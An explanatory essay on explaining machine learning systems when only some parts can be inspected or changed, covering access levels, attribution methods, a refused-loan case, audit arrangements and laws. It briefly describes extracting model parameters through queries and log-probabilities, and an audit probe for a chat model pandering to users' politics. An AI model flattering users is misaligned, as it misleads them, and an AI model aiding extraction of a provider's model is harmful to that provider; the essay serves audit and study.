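# Explaining Machine Learning Systems When Only Some Parts Can Be Inspected or Changed

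## The machine learning life cycle and the three places where it can be touched

Machine learning is a way of building software in which an algorithm extracts rules from examples instead of a person writing them. The result is a model, a function that takes an input, such as a loan application or a chat question, and returns an output, such as a risk score or a reply. Because no one wrote the rules, no one can look up the reason for a wrong or surprising output. Someone has to work out what the output depended on, and how much they can learn depends largely on which parts of the system they can inspect and which they can change.

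The machine learning life cycle runs from collecting training data, through training a model, to running it in a product. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divide it into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance, count three steps and treat testing as part of model development. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses only training and deployment in its catalogue of attacks. The number of stages is a matter of convenience. An explanation depends on what the stages produce, which is a body of training data, a trained model and a running service. Those are the three places where anyone can inspect or change the system.

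The sequence also loops. In Ashmore and colleagues' scheme, engineers whose model fails verification go back to retrain it or gather more data, and they can use records from the running system in the next round of training. A model that made an error may therefore no longer exist by the time somebody asks about the error.

### What each place contains

To prepare training data, engineers collect samples, add artificial or altered ones where real ones are scarce or dangerous to obtain, clean and convert the data, and often attach labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. Any of these steps can introduce an error that appears much later. For example, a lender's old loan files contain outcomes only for applicants the lender approved.

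The model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of the computation, and its weights, the numbers learned in training that fix how it responds. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time. The algorithm runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error against the labels, and computes for each weight a gradient: how much the error would change for a small change in that weight. It then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error:

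new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

After many rounds of training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Activations are the intermediate values a neural network computes while processing an input, and they differ from one input to the next.

Deployment covers everything that surrounds the model in use. In a chat product, it includes the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), documents that the service retrieves and adds to the question, and filters that block certain inputs or outputs. In a scoring product, it includes the decision threshold (the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or no) and often a person who reviews some cases. If two lenders run the same model on the same form and it estimates an 18% chance of default, the lender that refuses applicants above 20% will grant the loan and the one that refuses applicants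 above 15% will not.

Evidence from deployment is also the easiest to lose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that the activations and the full text assembled for the model to produce an answer are seldom kept unless someone arranged to store them.

### Reading without writing, and writing without reading

Read access means being able to inspect a part of the system, and write access means being able to change it. One often comes without the other, though people tend to assume they come together.

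A published model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, gives read access only. Readers learn something about how the developer made the model but can't change anything. The information is also limited. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) ranks a model card well below full records of training and testing.

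Hosted fine-tuning is the opposite case, because the customer can change the model's weights but cannot look at them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, and several companies have sold it as a service for models whose weights they keep private. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of examples, chooses a few settings such as the number of passes over the data, and receives the name and address of a new model. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such services as customization "without exposing internals". The customer can learn what the change did only by sending questions and comparing the answers. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested five commercial models after tuning them on new facts. In one example drawn from recent news, the tuned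 model could repeat the answer to a question from its training file but failed on a reworded version of the question.

The seller can also withdraw this kind of write access. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model.

### The levels of access

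Research on audits, in which an evaluator examines a system against stated criteria, has its own terms for access. Casper and colleagues give the fullest set, taking black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adding two more.

| Level | What the holder can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and observe outputs | Everything inside the model, and the filters and prompts around it as separate parts |
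| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as a few activations or the probabilities of candidate words | The rest of the internals; the line varies by arrangement |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model indirectly, including gradients and fine-tuning | A copy of the weights |
| White-box | Inspect and copy the weights, read activations and gradients, fine-tune | Training data and development records |
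| Outside-the-box | Study documentation, source code, training data, deployment details, internal test results | The model itself, unless another level comes with it |

Black-box access, also called query access, is usually through an API, a programming interface to a model hosted on someone else's computers. People with only this access can sometimes study a stand-in model whose internals they can inspect. White-box access can provide all of a model's weights, but the weights do not include the examples used to train it.

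Other authors define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box access, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies it as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies it as outside-the-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for access to the logs, prompts and retrieved documents that a company holds when it runs another company's model, and their white-box investigator has the training data as well as the weights. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses only black-box, white-box and outside-the-box. Saying that auditors "had grey-box access" therefore conveys very little without a list of what they had access to. How much access an audit needs is a separate dispute. The labels also fit deployment badly, because none of them covers the power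 to change a threshold or a prompt, which is often the quickest repair (any change to data, model or deployment meant to correct a behaviour).

### Kinds of explanation, and what each must reach

Most technical explanations of a single output are attributions, which assign scores to the things the output may have depended on. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats attribution as one problem. For a model f and an input x, the scores for the output f(x) can go to the features of x, the training examples, or the components of f.

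Input attribution, also called feature attribution, scores the parts of the input by their effect on the output. The simplest version removes or alters one part at a time and records how much the output changes, which requires only the ability to query the model. Faster versions use the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which requires access to the model's internals.

Data attribution scores each training example by how much the output would differ if the model had trained without it. This difference can be measured by retraining without the example or estimated from gradients. The method requires access to both the training data and the model.

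Component attribution assigns scores to a model's internal parts, such as single neurons or whole layers, by altering one while the model processes an input and measuring the effect on the output. This requires read and write access to activations, which a plain API does not offer.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. It is found by searching nearby inputs for one that changes the output. The search requires only queries, though it may take many. It also has to run against the deployed service, because in a lending system, the service applies the threshold that separates refusals from approvals.

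It is easy to read too much into these scores. Most input attribution methods compare an input with a chosen reference, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the resulting scores describe associations relative to that reference. They show what an outside change to a feature would do only under assumptions that authors rarely state. With the same model, an income of 30,000 can count against an applicant when the reference is the average approved borrower and in her favour when it is the average applicant. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model does, and a plausible explanation can be unfaithful.

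### Building a model that needs less explaining

All of these methods start from a trained model. The alternative is to constrain the model before training so that people can read it directly. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call this model-based interpretability, and call methods that extract information from a model after training post hoc.

An invented credit model shows the difference. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers, is ln(p / (1 − p)); it is zero when both are equally likely. Suppose the whole model is

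log-odds of repayment = 1.0 + 0.5 × years in current job − 0.8 × missed payments

An applicant with two years in the job and three missed payments gets log-odds of 1.0 + 1.0 − 2.4 = −0.4, which corresponds to a repayment probability of about 40%. Each missed payment lowered the log-odds by 0.8. This explanation is the model's own calculation, not the output of a separate method, so it must be faithful to the model, and a clerk can check the result with a calculator.

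Constraining a model may make it less accurate. Murdoch and colleagues recommend constrained models where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and they expect more complex models to predict better in settings such as image analysis, where a short formula is unlikely to work well. They also say that nobody should interpret the factors in a formula if small changes to the training data alter which factors remain in it. Post hoc methods do not affect predictive accuracy because they do not change the model, but their explanations of it may be wrong.

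Only the builder, or a buyer who has not yet signed a contract, can take this route, because only they can choose the model. Anyone who comes later has to explain the model already in place.

### One refused loan, three investigations

A useful explanation depends on who is asking as well as on which parts of the system they can reach. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a partly self-driving car that does not slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist and that she must step in. The engineers need a detailed record of every subsystem, and the driver's explanation would be useless to them. The paper also distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a system works overall, from local explanations, which explain a single decision.

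Access usually changes with the audience because, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes, different parties typically work with different views of the same system. For example, when a lender buys a credit model, the company that built it is the provider, the lender is the deployer, and the loan applicant is the affected person. The model estimates the applicant's chance of default at 24%, and the lender refuses her because its limit is 20%. The refusal is a mistake, since she has lived at one address for three years and has repaid every loan she has taken.

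The lender can inspect its logs but not the model's weights. It reruns her application, changing one field at a time, and finds that only "months at current address" changes the estimate much. She had left that field blank, and the lender's form sent a zero. With 36 in the field, the estimate falls to 11%. This method is called input attribution by query. The lender can now correct the form and, until that is done, send applications with blanks to a human reviewer. Raising the threshold to 25% would also have let her through, along with every other applicant between 20% and 25%. The lender cannot find out why a zero has such a large effect.

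Once the lender reports the case, the provider's engineers can use data attribution to find a batch of old records in which a zero meant "no fixed address" and most of the borrowers had defaulted. They can recode the batch and retrain the model, which changes the scores for every lender that uses it. But without the lender's logs, they would not know that blanks were arriving as zeros.

The applicant has a letter but cannot query the model, and she could not act on an account of old training records. She can use a counterfactual explanation, which the lender has to compute for her: the lender would have approved the loan if her file had shown three years at her address. She can then supply the missing figure and ask for a new decision, but she cannot tell whether the lender will refuse the next person who leaves the field blank.

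## Who can see and change what

The lender in the refused-loan case learned by trial and error what it could inspect and change. It could have learned this beforehand by making a written inventory of the training data, the model and the running service. For each, the inventory lists what people can read or change, who can do it, how long it takes and what it costs.

The lender's inventory has one line for the training data, which only the provider holds. It has two lines for the model, because the lender can send it as many test applications as the contract allows but cannot alter it. Most of the entries concern the service. The web team can correct the form in its next release, two weeks away. A developer could raise the threshold in a minute, but only the credit committee may approve that. A reviewer can start on the blank applications today, but if forty arrive each day and each takes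 ten minutes, the work fills nearly seven hours a day. The inventory records the delay, staff time and permission each repair requires, because without them all three would look equally available.

Companies often have not decided who will monitor and maintain a model once it is in use. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) interviewed 36 people at Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes. Asked who would do this work, some named service technicians, automation engineers or machine operators, while others thought it needed a data scientist. If nobody has the job, no one will change the model even though it can be changed, so the inventory should give the name of the person responsible.

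Each entry also needs its evidence and a date. The evidence may be a contract, documentation or a test, but only a test shows that the access works.

### The inventory for six roles

The table shows what each role can usually see and change. Individual entries vary with contracts and laws, the times are approximate, and one organisation can hold two roles.

| Role | Training data | Model | Running service | Speed and cost |
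|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Reads and changes it | Reads and changes it | Controls its own filters and hosting; rarely sees a customer's forms, thresholds or later decisions | Filters in hours; retraining in days to months, at high cost |
| Company that fine-tunes an open model | Has its own added examples; has the original data only if the developer published it | Reads and changes all of it | Reads and changes all of it | A new tuning run in hours or days; needs hardware and specialists |
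| Customer of a hosted model | None | Queries; on some models also log-probabilities, reasoning summaries or fine-tuning | Own prompt, documents, filters and logs, but not the provider's filters | Prompt in minutes; pays for each query; other changes wait for the provider |
| Deployer of a bought-in product | None, unless the contract grants it | Queries through the product | Thresholds, human review, own logs, and any settings the vendor offers | Settings the same day; the rest waits for the vendor's next release |
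| Outside auditor | Whatever the audit terms grant | From queries up to full weights, again by agreement | Documents and log samples; changes nothing | Weeks, within a fixed engagement; the audited company makes any repair |
| Affected person | Own records at most | None | Sees the decision; can correct a record or ask for a review | Days to weeks; little money but much effort |

No row in the table is complete, including the provider's. A provider that hosts a model can see the requests customers send, but it may have agreed not to keep them. OpenAI, for example, offers eligible API customers an arrangement called Zero Data Retention. Customers that choose it for privacy should store their own requests and answers, because the provider will not be able to look them up later.

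People at the bottom of the table can still ignore the output, a power that system diagrams tend to omit. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) describes pulp mills where vibration sensors feed a model that recommends actions. Vibration analysts help to develop the model and can tell its engineers when a prediction relies too heavily on one measurement. The mill's operators receive only the recommendations, which they accept or reject. Faubel and colleagues report that workers bypass deployed models whose accuracy or explanations disappoint them. An engineer who inspects only the model would miss this, because the model keeps producing recommendations whether or not anyone follows them.

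### What a hosted model exposes in October 2026

The entry for hosted models goes out of date fastest, and it can differ between two models from the same company, as it does among OpenAI's current models.

Log-probabilities are the most useful thing a hosted model can return besides its text. They are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, or to words it might have written instead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) points out that subtracting one answer's log-probability from another's gives the log-odds between them, without access to the model's internals. Suppose a model still answers "yes" to a question after someone deletes a sentence from the question, but the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 60%, with "no" making up the rest. The log-odds of "yes" have dropped from 2.9 to 0.4, but a customer who sees only the text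 would conclude that the sentence did not matter.

Contributors to the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 after turning off reasoning, so that the model answered without working through the problem first. The original GPT-5 models reject the request with an error message. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta therefore overgeneralized about GPT-5 when they wrote in June 2026 that the Claude and GPT-5 families expose no log-probabilities to users. For Claude, a customer should assume that log-probabilities are unavailable unless a test call returns some.

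The newer GPT-6 models follow the same rule. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so their users can't get log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it. But if a company runs Terra with reasoning on and turns it off only to collect log-probabilities, it is measuring a configuration its users don't use. Terra's answers may depend on different parts of the question when reasoning is off.

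The same rule removes the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. With reasoning on, a customer cannot reduce the randomness, so she has to send each version of a question several times to tell the effect of deleting a sentence from ordinary variation.

That raises the cost, which she can estimate from the prices on the model's reference page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. If a 2,000-token prompt contains forty sentences, deleting each sentence in turn and sending every version five times takes 200 queries. If each query produces 500 tokens of output, including reasoning, it costs about 4.5 cents, so explaining one answer costs about $9. The 200 queries use half a million tokens, which is within the one-minute limit for the lowest customer tier.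 At that price she could reasonably investigate a complaint, but explaining every answer a service gives would be expensive.

Customers do not get the full text of the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's API reference lists a setting that returns a summary. They can use the summary to decide what to test, though it may omit the step that determined the answer.

Customers cannot fine-tune Astra either, since its reference page lists the function as unsupported. Since July 2, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an organisation can start a new tuning job on OpenAI's older models only if it has run a tuned model in the past 60 days. A company that listed "can retrain" in its inventory in spring and then stopped using its tuned model may have lost the option without noticing. Tessl, a software vendor, reports that business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and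 Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

An explanation holds only for the version of a model that someone tested, so it matters whether that version stays fixed. OpenAI's "snapshots" are versions that customers can lock in so that behaviour stays the same. GPT-5.1 has one dated November 13, 2025, which OpenAI plans to shut down on April 1, 2027. The only snapshot OpenAI lists for Astra is "gpt-6-astra", which has no date. A customer who uses that name in September and again in December cannot tell from the name whether the model has changed.

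### Released weights, with and without the training data

A company that downloads an open model avoids most of these limits. It can read the model's activations, fine-tune it at any time and keep using the same version indefinitely. It usually lacks the training data, because developers of open models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen release the weights but not the data. A few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, release both.

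Access to the original training data can help a company trace a fault in a fine-tuned model. Suppose a company tunes an open model on its own support tickets, and the tuned model starts to recommend a discontinued product. The company can ask the original model the same question. If the original doesn't recommend the product, the tickets are the likely source, and the company can search them, remove the bad examples and tune again. If it does, the cause predates the company's tuning. The company could then look for the passages responsible if the original training data were published, but with only the weights it can suppress the behaviour without being able to find the examples that produced it.

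Some developers publish descriptions of their training data instead of the data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford-led researchers, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, including training data. Buyers can use these scores to compare suppliers. But a developer can describe its data sources well without releasing any of the examples that data attribution needs.

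### What practitioners use

Far more people explain models through their inputs than through their training data. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining trained models. Of these, 24 (70.6%) chose feature attribution and only three chose data attribution. Research has a similar slant, with about 2% of 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences focusing mainly on data attribution.

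Scarce access to training data could help explain this, but the survey doesn't show whether it does. When respondents gave reasons for picking a method, 52.9% cited ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% cited its popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Access was not among the reported reasons. The sample is also small, with 17.6% of respondents in industry and 70.6% at universities, where researchers often work with public data and open models.

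Thirteen of the 34 had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow. Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute part of this trouble to explanation methods, most of which don't specify which part of the system an explanation should help change, who may change it, or within what limits. They contrast a developer, who can modify training data or weights, with a specialist who wants a safety rule enforced but has no authority to retrain the model. A chart of important features helps only the developer.

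In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of 34 respondents said explanation methods had helped them significantly or moderately, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that explanations rarely influence real work. The researchers reply that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Both cautions are reasonable. It is also possible that the methods help people understand their data, which 58.8% of respondents gave as a goal, but help less when someone has to act.

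*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge work on explaining models by the decisions it makes possible, and it matches audiences with actions. Developers curate training data and remove or strengthen behaviours. Engineers who deploy a model debug failures in their application, domain experts check its reasoning and refine their working methods, and end users decide whether to trust an output or override it. Policymakers and auditors enforce rules.

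This is close to the role table above, but it sorts people by what they want to do and gives little information about what they can access. A deployment engineer who finds that a failure comes from the weights can repair it if she runs an open model. If she rents a hosted one, she has to work around the failure in the prompt or report it and wait for a fix. Orgad and colleagues do recognise that most methods work only on models whose weights are available, which they call the "open-weights assumption". They note that worry about the most powerful models motivates much of this research, yet researchers can't access the weights of many of those models.

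Not everyone agrees that research should be judged by what it lets people do. Orgad and colleagues cite the researcher David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven work by arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work has value and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible. This disagreement is about how to run a research field, and Bau's argument doesn't change which method to choose when someone has to explain a particular refusal this week. That person needs a method that works with the access they have.

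Older interviews also found that explanations went mostly to the people who build models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Organisations that used explanations of single decisions mostly gave them to their own machine learning engineers, who checked a model before release. Some loan officers and content moderators also received them, but people affected by the decisions seldom did. In the 2023 industrial interviews, Decker and colleagues found that methods for tracing a prediction to training examples were not yet popular, and that suitable data was often scarce or restricted. Ten of the 34 respondents in the 2026 survey counted non-experts among their intended audience. That may be progress, but most respondents were academics, so the survey is a poor guide to what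 companies do.

### How an inventory goes wrong

The most common error in making an inventory is probably copying entries from documentation without testing them. In the forum thread on GPT-5.2, one contributor tried several ways of requesting log-probabilities. With one parameter alone, the request succeeded but returned none. With a different parameter, it returned the log-probability of the word the model had chosen. Calculating log-odds requires the probabilities of two answers, so that one value is not enough. When the contributor used both parameters and asked for two or more candidate words, the request worked on GPT-5.1 but failed with a server error on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Another contributor later got twenty candidates from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. An inventory entry listing log-probabilities as available would therefore have been right or wrong depending on the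 model, the parameters and the week.

Turning on one feature can block access to another. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wanted to use log-probabilities to measure a model's confidence in the labels it assigned to texts. The log-probabilities arrived normally until the developer turned on structured outputs, which force the reply into a fixed format. After that, the list of log-probabilities was empty. Software that sorts documents is likely to need a fixed format, so a test without structured outputs would have wrongly suggested that the software could get log-probabilities.

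Access also depends on the route to the model. Chlenski and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them from Gemini through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, and learned that this interface did not yet support them. Reference documentation does not always mention such differences. *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* describes a setting that GPT-5.4 accepted and GPT-5.2 refused, although the reference did not mention the difference. The test for an inventory should therefore use the same model, route and settings as the live service, and someone should check that the reply contains the data, not just a success code.

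Another error is to mistake a filter for the model. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra include training the model to respect security boundaries and, separately, automated checks designed to block harmful responses. From outside, a refusal caused by either can look the same. For example, suppose an IT help desk's assistant refuses to explain how to reset a firewall password. The staff delete one word at a time from the prompt, find that the refusal disappears without "firewall", and conclude that the model has learned to avoid the word. If an automated check caused the refusal, they are right that the word triggers it but wrong about what the model learned. They might spend weeks rewriting the prompt when only the provider can adjust the check.

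The staff can narrow down the cause by switching off their own filters in a test environment and repeating the question, which shows whether the fault is on their side. An error code or a reply that breaks off halfway suggests a check outside the model, but there may still be one without either sign. After that, they have to ask the provider. Until they get an answer, the accurate entry in the inventory is "model or provider's filter, unknown".

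Deployers also overlook text they supplied themselves. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 guide that Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files it can read, such as the AGENTS.md files that programmers leave for coding assistants, and strongly recommends auditing these files. An assistant that keeps stopping to ask for approval may be following an instruction that someone wrote a year ago and forgot. OpenAI suggests a prompt that makes the model name the file and quote the instruction behind a pause. The model's answer may be wrong, but removing the file and running the task again shows whether the file was the cause.

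The last common error is to assume that the model stays the same. Providers announce many changes, but the notices may not reach everyone who uses the model. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a page from the monitoring service Change Radar, records that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from March 9, 2026, ahead of their retirement on March 31. Microsoft notifies its own customers, so a hospital that buys a product built on GPT-4o from one of them will hear of the upgrade only if the seller passes the notice on.

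Switching models can also remove access. In the forum post *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini lost log-probabilities and asked for another way to score confidence. OpenAI advises developers to compare the old and new models' outputs on representative requests before switching. Developers should also rerun their explanation method, because a new model can fail to support it even when the answers are the same.

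Customers who cannot lock the model to one version can still watch for changes. They can send the same test questions on a schedule and store the answers with the date and model name. Because answers vary between runs, they need several runs at the start to learn how much variation is normal. A later shift beyond that range means that the model, a filter or the service around it has changed, and that any explanation made before the shift needs retesting.

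## Why access is withheld, and how it can be obtained

Many gaps in an inventory exist because somebody refused access, and the reason for the refusal often suggests what to ask for instead. For example, a provider that fears a leak may still let an auditor study the model at the provider's offices, but it can't share records it has deleted.

### Reasons for refusing, and how far they reach

A company may withhold access to all three places on grounds of trade secrecy because it regards its data sources, model design and system prompt as valuable to competitors. The law protects a trade secret only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, but the owner can show it to someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement without losing that protection. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to turn away an inspector who has signed one, though it is a good reason to refuse to hand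 out copies. In the Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argues that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, they can get access to AI systems too.

Providers also worry that outsiders will copy a model by studying its outputs, so they withhold the model and limit how much detail the running service returns. The invented credit model from earlier, log-odds = 1.0 + 0.5 × years in job − 0.8 × missed payments, shows how few queries copying can take. A rival who knows only that the model is a formula of this kind submits three made-up applicants. The first has no years in the job and no missed payments, and the service returns a repayment probability of 73.1%, which is log-odds of 1.0. Adding one year in the job raises the log-odds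 to 1.5, and adding one missed payment instead lowers them to 0.2. Subtracting 1.0 from each gives the coefficients, 0.5 and −0.8, so the rival has the whole formula after three queries. If the service also returned the gradient of the log-odds as an explanation, one query would be enough, because the gradient of such a formula is its list of coefficients.

Large models are much harder to copy, but parts of them can be recovered. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models through the public API for under $20, with the help of log-probabilities. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would pose little risk, but that sharing the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest letting the developer object to a particular request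 and having someone rule on the objection.

The risk that someone will copy a model justifies query limits and rounded probabilities for the public. It is a weaker reason to restrict an auditor whose name, contract and query log the provider has on file. But it is a reason against letting auditors keep the weights on their own computers, since the weights could be stolen from there too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole one of its keys to public models and later probed its servers, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

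Privacy is a reason to withhold training data that contains personal information, and it can also be a reason to withhold explanations. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested whether an attacker could tell from an explanation that a particular record had been in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis. A model's predictions tend to be more confident on examples it was trained on, so small changes to those inputs change the output less, which leaves a pattern in the gradients. Explanations computed from gradients revealed a significant amount about individual records, while explanations made by altering the input and observing the output revealed less. Data attribution that displays the most influential training records discloses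 those records directly.

These findings support limiting who receives gradient explanations and training records. A provider could still search its own data on a customer's behalf. In the refused-loan case, the provider could tell the lender what the zeros in the old records meant without naming any borrower. Regulators may be able to see the records themselves, although EU authorities must keep their handling of personal data necessary and proportionate (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

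Copyright and licences also restrict access to training data. A developer that licensed a newspaper's archive may have promised not to pass it on, and publishing a collection of scraped books could infringe copyright. The developer can often still let outsiders inspect the data under supervision. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed with the company that their side would inspect its training data in a secured room, on a computer without internet access. If a licence forbids even supervised inspection, the developer has to ask the licensor for permission.

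An agreement cannot provide access to records that were never kept or have been deleted. Engineers may not have recorded which filtered version of a dataset a model was trained on, and data-protection rules sometimes require a deployer to delete old requests. A deployer can only prepare for future cases, by keeping its own records for as long as the rules allow.

Retraining is expensive, so a provider will rarely do it for one customer, and this usually closes off write access to the model. The expense also rules out the most direct form of data attribution, which is to retrain the model without each record in turn. Testing 1,000 suspect records this way takes 1,000 training runs. Removing all of them together takes one run and still shows whether the group matters. The cost of retraining doesn't justify denying access to read the data. Rules that forbid changes to a model once a regulator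 has approved it, as in medicine, don't justify it either, because they still allow people to study the model.

### Contracts, secure rooms, remote analysis and documents

A buyer can obtain access most easily before signing a contract, while it can still choose another provider. The lender could have asked for notice of model changes, continued use of the old version for six months, and a test account with a high query limit. With those terms, it could run input attribution and search for counterfactual explanations on a model that stays the same. It could also have asked the provider to trace any reported fault through the training data within thirty days, which would give the lender the result of data attribution without access to the data. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get any of these terms.

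An auditor gets the most access in a secure room on the developer's premises, working on the developer's machines and leaving without a copy. The auditor can use every method that needs weights, including component attribution and fine-tuning, and the developer can put the training data on the same machines. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. They borrow confidentiality training, client-specific terms of engagement, and rules against conflicts of interest from financial auditing. They are unsure whether companies could enforce such rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on employees without a law to back them.

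Remote services can run many of the same analyses without the travel. The auditor sends a program to the developer's servers, which run it on the weights and return only the result. In one proposed version, the auditor first develops the program on a mock model and mock data, to which she has complete access. The developer then runs it on the real model and data.

Casper and colleagues illustrate what this adds to queries with an auditor who wants to know whether a chat model panders to its users' politics. She could query the model and look for flattery in its answers, but with access to activations she can also train a small classifier to predict from them whether the user described himself as liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do so, the model is probably not using that information, and this is stronger evidence than finding no flattery in its answers. The server has to return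 only one number, the classifier's accuracy. But someone could also write a program that secretly extracts enough values to rebuild the model, and Casper and colleagues say that designing a service both flexible and secure remains an open problem. A cryptographic proof could confirm that a result came from the model the provider named.

Documentation helps an investigator decide where to look, although it explains nothing by itself. If a developer's notes record that everyone who labelled the data came from one country, an auditor knows which biases to test for first. Private documents are usually more useful than public ones. In a 2025 review of Anthropic, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Public descriptions can be too broad to use. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gave OpenAI zero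 for its disclosure of how it acquired training data. OpenAI had said that the data included public information and information from partners, users and human trainers.

People disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to query the system, because the results are certain to come from the system under audit and the same test still works after the company retrains its model. They decide whether an auditor needs more access by treating the audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a lender's model treats men and women alike, chooses how often she is willing to accuse a lender wrongly, and works out what evidence would overturn the presumption. If 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex would provide that evidence, she needs only queries. But she would need to see the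 training data to check a lender's claim that it removed sex from that data, since no number of queries could verify this.

Casper and colleagues object that although queries can reveal failures, they can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. Cen and Alur accept that queries leave some things hidden, including the developer's intentions and working practices. The disagreement matters less once the auditor has a specific question, because a provider will find it harder to refuse a request for one named record than a request for "white-box access".

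### Access that the law can compel

Most laws on access give it to regulators, researchers or auditors, and few give it to the customer who has to explain an output.

| Law | Who gains access | What it opens | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty to inform deployers | Deployers of high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | Instructions on accuracy, limits, and how to interpret outputs and logs | Postponed to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
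| EU AI Act, evaluation of general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents; the model through an API; source code | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Non-public data from very large platforms and search engines | Application procedure open since October 29, 2025 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | A hiring tool's results for different groups | In force |
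| California SB 53 | The public and the state | Developers' safety plans; incident reports | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The public and the state | Developers' safety plans; incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The postponement comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, a European lender that wants instructions for interpreting a credit model it has bought has to get them through its contract.

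The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's power over general-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model. An evaluation could produce explanations that no customer could obtain, but the law doesn't let the Commission share its access with customers.

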